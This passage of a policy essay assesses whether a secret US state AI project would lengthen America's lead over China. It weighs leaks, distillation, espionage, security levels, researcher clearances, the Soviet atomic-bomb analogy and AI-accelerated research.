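Reinforcement learning was one of the methods Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. OpenAI announced o1 three months after his essay, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had published its own working recipe. He had predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, so China got this breakthrough sooner than he feared.

DeepSeek probably didn't need a leak to develop R1, however, because it had published the model's learning algorithm four months before the essay came out. Nobody can rule out that stolen information also helped, but parallel research explains the dates well enough.

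Harris and Harris use another DeepSeek model, V3, as an example of how valuable a simple secret can be. They say three techniques made it more than ten times as compute-efficient. But DeepSeek developed and published those techniques itself, so security in San Francisco could not have kept them from China. A tenfold gain from one insight also looks unusual. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most changes reduced the compute needed for small models by less than a factor of two.

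The lags can also be compared with the advantage Aschenbrenner had in mind, which was secrets worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. Figures from the think tank IFP imply just over three months of lead per doubling of compute. At that rate, such secrets would add about 11 to 22 months.

So far there is little sign that better methods have added to the lead America gets from computing power. Its actual lead is about half the 13 months that IFP expects from computing power alone. IFP attributes the shortfall to distillation. Leaks could also have erased whatever lead American laboratories' methods would have given them, as Aschenbrenner would expect. Or Chinese methods may be about as good as American ones. The average lag fits all three explanations, so it can't show how much a secure project would gain.

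### What a silent project takes away from rivals

If a state project released nothing, rivals could no longer distill its models. The estimates for ending all distillation imply that the lead would grow by roughly three to seven months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If this is right, withholding the project's models could matter more than keeping its methods secret.

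Secrecy would help less if American companies kept selling models nearly as good as the project's. Rivals could distil those instead, as Moonshot reportedly did when it switched to Google's and Meta's models. A complete ban on strong public models would prevent this, but it would greatly harm American customers and the companies that serve them.

Secrecy also keeps rivals from learning that a result is possible, as they did when OpenAI announced o1. A state project has no customers to win, so it could keep such a result secret far longer than the seven months OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it.

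The project's existence would be harder to hide. If several hundred well-known researchers stopped publishing and a government started buying vast numbers of chips, foreign intelligence services would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb. Rivals might well conclude from a similar silence that some method had worked, though they would not learn which one.

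The project would gain less from keeping its papers secret, because leading companies already publish few details of their best methods. It could also keep reading what Chinese laboratories publish without publishing its own work.

### What secrecy leaves in place

Secrecy at home can't stop researchers abroad from having the same ideas. Withholding Mythos Preview did not stop OpenAI from matching it on a security test within weeks. But if a state project absorbed all the American laboratories, its nearest remaining rivals would be several months further behind. The fastest American rival typically matches a new leading model in about seven weeks, compared with about seven months for Chinese developers.

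The merger would produce that longer lead even if the project kept no secrets. It would also leave fewer independent teams trying different ideas, so the merged laboratories might make fewer discoveries.

People who already know the methods are another problem. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but his proposed project would take only a few hundred researchers. The rest would still know the methods, and some could go to work abroad. Their knowledge would gradually go out of date, so leaks through them would matter most in the project's first year or two. Harris and Harris advise the government to decide in advance what to do about researchers who fail its security checks.

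Espionage would continue too. A single project holding every important secret would be an even better target than several companies are now. Foreign agents could also try to slow the project down through sabotage, which *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues may be easier than stealing a model's weights. A secure network can limit the data going out, but researchers have to bring in huge amounts of training data, which an attacker could tamper with.

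### Whether laboratories could resist a state

A report from RAND, a research institute, defines the five levels usually used to assess security for model weights. The highest, SL5, should defeat most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware does not yet exist. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 might be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones.

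Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and they advise the government to assume that China knows all of the laboratories' algorithmic secrets. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone copy some of the company's most valuable material. He said managers left the flaws unfixed for months.

Much of this testimony comes from unnamed people, and the authors want a major government security effort. They also say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. Their advice is a sensible precaution but weak evidence that China really has everything. The interviews date from 2025 or earlier, and several researchers said security had recently improved.

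In an October 2026 case, the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The accusation is unproven, and officials have not said that a foreign state was involved. Still, if an expert can explain a secret in ten minutes, a recorder could capture it without anyone breaking into a computer.

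A government could keep secrets better than a company. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal AGI weights if this were its top priority, even after a private crash programme on security, and that only something like a government project could bring the probability below 10 per cent. This is one person's guess, and it covers only weights. Methods are harder to protect because a researcher can remember them, whereas weights are an enormous file that guards can watch for on the network.

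Data centre equipment is a further weakness. Harris and Harris found that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, some of which could be used for spying or sabotage. Moving that production to the United States would take years.

### The price of compartments and clearances

Intelligence agencies divide secret work into compartments, so that each person knows only what their task requires. This limits what one spy can learn, but it also stops colleagues from learning from one another. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* lists the likely effects on AI research. Staff would wait for permission to run experiments, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer people to discuss ideas with. They might also be unable to use the newest models in their work. Safety research could suffer most, because much of it involves probing the most powerful model available.

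Requiring security clearances would shrink the pool of researchers. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of such researchers were born abroad and that "a pretty high portion" of the staff were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris say that China puts pressure on such people through relatives and property at home, so a project would have to vet them closely. They report that the ordinary process for Top Secret clearance is too slow. They suggest expanding a scheme that lets US national laboratories employ foreigners, and think many researchers would accept a remote site and constant monitoring for the chance to work on superintelligence.

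Aschenbrenner argues that tighter security is worth some delay in research. If it slows research by 10 per cent, he says, the United States keeps 90 per cent of its progress as a national advantage, whereas it keeps none if China steals everything instantly. But American laboratories have held leads of several months with the poor security he describes, so his comparison understates the advantage they have without tighter security. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown.

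A rough calculation shows how much slowdown would be worth accepting. It again measures the lead by the number of advances that rivals lack, and assumes that secrets last 12 months without extra security.

| Cut in the monthly risk of losing a secret | How the risk behaves | New lifetime (months) | Change in lead if research slows by 10% | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | Rises with the secret's age | 13.4 | +1% | 11% |
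| One-fifth | Constant | 15 | +13% | 20% |
| One-half | Rises with the secret's age | 17 | +27% | 29% |
| One-half | Constant | 24 | +80% | 50% |

If most secrets are lost through independent discovery, security can remove only a small part of the risk, and even a modest slowdown cancels most of the benefit. The project can accept a much larger slowdown if most are lost through theft and gossip. The table also overstates the benefit of secrecy because it leaves out rivals' own advances, which would help them gain ground on a slower project.

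Losing foreign researchers could slow a state project more than paperwork would. If the project had to turn away half its potential staff and progress fell in proportion, the slowdown would cancel the benefit of even doubling how long each secret lasts. Progress would probably fall by less than half, because it also depends on scarce chips for experiments, but a 10 per cent slowdown seems optimistic for a project that excludes so many people.

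### The Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later, using a close copy of the American design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed the security checks at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence detailed information about that design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. On that estimate, even perfect protection against spies would have extended the American lead only to five or six years, an increase of a quarter to a half.

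Aschenbrenner's favourite example dates from 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. German researchers had no published American figure to check this against and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Aschenbrenner says this mistake doomed the German effort.

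That is probably too strong, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out in 1941 that impurities could explain the poor result. The Germans therefore had reason to doubt it without Fermi's data. Still, the example shows that a secret can be valuable just by leaving a rival's mistake uncorrected. AI laboratories make similar mistakes when they dismiss an idea that looks useless in a small model but would have worked in a large one.

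The four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb are a poor forecast for AI. In 1945 it had no working reactor and little uranium, and producing enough plutonium took up much of the time. Chinese AI companies are starting from a much stronger position, with data centres, skilled staff and models that are months behind the best American ones. Access to chips may still hold them back, as plutonium production held back the Soviet Union.

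A stolen AI model would also be easier to use than stolen atomic secrets. The Soviets could make little use of Fuchs's information until their factories had produced plutonium, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once.

The bomb was hardly a secret after August 1945. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that it worked, and within days the US government published an official account of the science behind it. The four years until the first Soviet test are therefore closer to a measure of how long replication takes than of how long a secret stays useful. They also measure the time to reach a fixed target, whereas by the time an AI developer matches the leader's model, the leader usually has a better one.

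### What a few months would be worth

Aschenbrenner believes that even a short lead could be decisive once AI does much of the research on new AI. Suppose a leader reaches that point six months before its rival, and AI then makes research three times as fast. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace. If research becomes ten times as fast, it makes five years' worth. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in capability is far larger than a six-month lead would have produced before.

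The leader could use part of that advantage to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, and that one or two months would leave none. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that the dangerous technology would still spread once the lead ended, unless the leader or its government had by then found a way to stop others from building it.

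A more valuable advance is also a more attractive target for theft. If a rival stole the weights of a model that could do AI research, it could start using the model immediately, and the lead might disappear in a day. Aschenbrenner says this scenario worries him most.

There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Staff at leading laboratories told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of their code. Anthropic's heavy internal use of Mythos Preview and the faster pace of American releases also suggest a speedup, though each release may be a smaller step. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement.

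The capability scores published by mid-2026 did not show the same acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, hardly faster than the roughly 15 Epoch had measured before. If AI was making researchers several times as productive, something else was limiting progress, most likely the supply of chips for experiments. But the index covers only released models, so it would miss a recent speed-up inside a laboratory.

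Rivals can use AI for their research too. Chinese companies already have coding agents not far behind the best American ones, so only the difference between the two sides' tools adds to the lead. A state project would have the largest advantage if its unreleased models were much better than anything its rivals could use, and if its researchers could use them freely. The strictest security rules would make free use difficult.
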